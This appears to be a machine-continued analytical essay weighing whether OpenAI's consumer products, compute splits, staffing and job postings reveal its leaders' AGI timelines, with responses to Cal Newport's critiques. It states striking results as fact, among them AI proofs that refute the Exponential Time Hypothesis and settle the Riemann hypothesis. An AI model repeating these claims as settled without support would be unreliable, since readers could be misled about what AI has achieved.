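The calculation treats OpenAI as having a single expectation, but its leaders have given several. Altman gave the end of 2026 as the date for an internal AGI, while Brockman allowed a couple of years from the spring. The company's March 2028 date for a fully automated researcher would be odd if OpenAI already had AGI 15 months earlier. The leaders may mean different things by AGI, or may disagree about when it will arrive.

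Friar is OpenAI's finance chief, and a finance chief should plan for AGI being late even if she expects it early. The Information reported that she had concerns about whether OpenAI was ready to go public and could support its commitments to pay for AI servers, and that Altman had left her out of some key meetings. Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher who is now a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, said that whether OpenAI has the best model is "the wrong question" (The Irish Times, *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026, reprinting a Financial Times report). She thought the habits of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users protect the company better than its research does.

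Views may also differ by rank. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, an engineer at Anthropic, as writing that AI could cause human extinction within the next few years and that more senior employees are generally more worried about it. If greater worry reflects a shorter timeline, and the same pattern holds at OpenAI, then the people who approve new products there expect AGI sooner than the people who build them.

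The researchers also disagree among themselves. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on models that reason, left in January 2026. The leadership had refused his request for more staff and compute to work on continuous learning, in which models learn from new data without forgetting what they knew. Pachocki thought the existing kind of language model was more promising.

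The dispute over Tworek's research fits the critics' argument less well than the headline suggests, although it looks at first like a company giving up research for its product. A lab that expected its existing models to reach AGI in three years might well turn down a new approach like Tworek's, while a lab that thought AGI was 15 years away would have good reason to fund it. The dispute could equally be about ChatGPT's competition with Gemini.

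When executives disagree about when AGI will arrive, their company is more likely to invest in consumer products and large models at the same time. Suppose five executives can each start a large project, and each has an even chance of expecting AGI by 2028. If their views were independent, the chance that at least one of them expected it later would be 97 percent. That executive could build an ad business for the 2030s while the others trained the largest model they could afford. The real figure is lower because colleagues influence each other, and Altman had to agree to something as large as the io purchase. Still, a consumer product is often evidence only that someone with a budget expected the economy to stay ordinary for a while.

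Research and development accounted for some $19 billion of the $34 billion or so that OpenAI spent in 2025, and sales and marketing for a little under $6 billion, according to the Financial Times figures in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). A company run entirely by people who expected AGI to be far off could have spent the same amounts, since research and development includes work on products.

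### Newport's diagnosis after a year

Newport suggested that OpenAI released Sora because it had found its technology too weak to remake the world all at once. Events in the year since then partly test his claim about the technology.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Anthropic also reported a score of about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, roughly eight times the best score in October 2025.

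AI also settled famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, The New York Times reported. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Software checked every step of both proofs.

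ChatGPT's ad business grew over the same year. A lab can evidently build an ad business while its technology improves very quickly, so the ads were weak evidence that the technology had stalled.

Newport may still have been right about what OpenAI had in October 2025, since an agent that fails at 39 freelance projects out of 40 will not transform the economy. If he meant that the weakness would last, he was wrong. He was still slow to be impressed in May, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős and he sent the AI critic Gary Marcus a summary of the result and its limitations (Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*). It is harder to qualify the results since then in the same way.

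Newport's complaint about products has held up better. In *Who Asked For This?*, from the spring of 2026, he argued that most people still used AI as a wordier Google, and that it had probably improved their lives less than the iPod did. A model could prove the Riemann hypothesis without changing how most people use AI or how much it improves their lives.

The new results also leave open how close AGI is. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to match a professional on nearly six projects in ten. Freelance projects usually come with written instructions and end with a file to deliver, so they leave out much of what employees do, such as working out over several months what a client wants. The index also covers only work done on a computer. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in August that Astra wasn't "building new branches of mathematics". The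 proof of the Riemann hypothesis answers a question that a person asked in 1859, whereas Hassabis's standard for AGI, which includes devising a theory like general relativity, also requires coming up with the question.

Newport has since changed his account of what the labs believe. In *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, Newport (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had "long embraced" a messianic view of themselves as humanity's only hope against superintelligent AI. If OpenAI's leaders have long held that view, they presumably held it when they launched Sora, so the app was not a sign that they had lost it. Newport could reconcile the two essays by saying that the researchers believe in superintelligence and the product executives don't. That is plausible, but Sora would then be evidence only about what the product executives believe.

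### Observations that would tell more

The most useful evidence would come from decisions in which a consumer product and AGI research compete for the same people or chips. OpenAI made such a decision in December 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman's "code red" memo told staff to delay work on both autonomous agents and advertising so that they could improve ChatGPT. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, by Schechner, Jin and Hagey, described this as Altman taking sides in a "philosophical divide" between popularity with consumers and great research.

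Critics rarely mention the delay to agents, although it supports their argument better than the ads do. Agents are on OpenAI's path to an automated researcher, and a company in a hurry to reach AGI would be reluctant to delay them to improve a chatbot. But improving ChatGPT partly means improving its underlying language model, which agents also use, and the pause on side projects such as Sora was to last only eight weeks.

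OpenAI's division of computing power between research and serving users would be better evidence if the company published it regularly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training models, $1 billion for other research and $1.8 billion for running models for users, which makes research and training about 69 percent of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 share at only about half.

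OpenAI's total computing capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, so research and training could get more computing even as their share fell. If the shares applied to the chips OpenAI had at the end of each year, research and training went from the equivalent of about 270,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 870,000. A critic could still reasonably cite the drop in share.

The drop makes one of OpenAI's statements harder to accept. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that "long-term, foundational research" took most of the company's compute and investment. If all research and training used about half of the compute in 2025, long-term research alone can hardly have used most of it, unless OpenAI counts differently or changed how it divides its compute very quickly.

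Outsiders will also find the division harder to interpret as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Running an agent for a researcher uses chips much as running one for a customer does, so a rising share for running models could mean more consumer products or more automated research.

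Records of individual decisions would avoid this problem. Current and former employees told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI often moved computing resources between teams at the last minute, according to CTech. A list of those moves, showing which team lost chips and which team got them, would be better evidence than any product launch. The Financial Times report gives only a few details of this kind. Researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests for compute refused, and people on the Sora and image generation teams also felt neglected. So consumer video was not obviously getting compute at research's expense.

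Staff moves are easier to see from outside. OpenAI broke up its robotics team in November 2026 and moved the researchers to other teams as its general-purpose models began to run robots (Shao 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). Moving them to advertising would have been strong evidence for the critics, because OpenAI would have been giving up research skills that are very hard to hire for.

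Job advertisements are less useful than they look. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that in March only 7 percent of OpenAI's open positions were in research, while 28 percent were in sales and related work, up from 18 percent a year earlier. But Anthropic, which has one of the shortest stated timelines, was devoting an even larger share to sales, 31 percent, so a large sales share doesn't reliably indicate long timelines. Openings also show which jobs a company is trying to fill rather than who already works there, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

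The details of the job advertisements are more interesting than the totals. OpenAI had 15 openings for its consumer device and 21 for designing its own chips, which could serve either research or products. It also had one opening for a service that would train people, certify their skills and match them with employers. A company that expected AI to outperform people at most work by 2028 would have reason to question whether there would be a market for that service, although it might also expect many people to need new jobs.

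A sustained cut to research would be the clearest evidence. Suppose OpenAI moved chips from research to serving free users for two quarters, leaving research with fewer chips in total, not just a smaller share. If a lab with a short timeline would do this with probability 0.1 and any other lab with probability 0.4, the likelihood ratio would be 0.25, and a 50% estimate that OpenAI has a short timeline would fall to 20%. If OpenAI instead cut the free service sharply to give its researchers more chips, and the probabilities were reversed, the estimate would rise to 80%.
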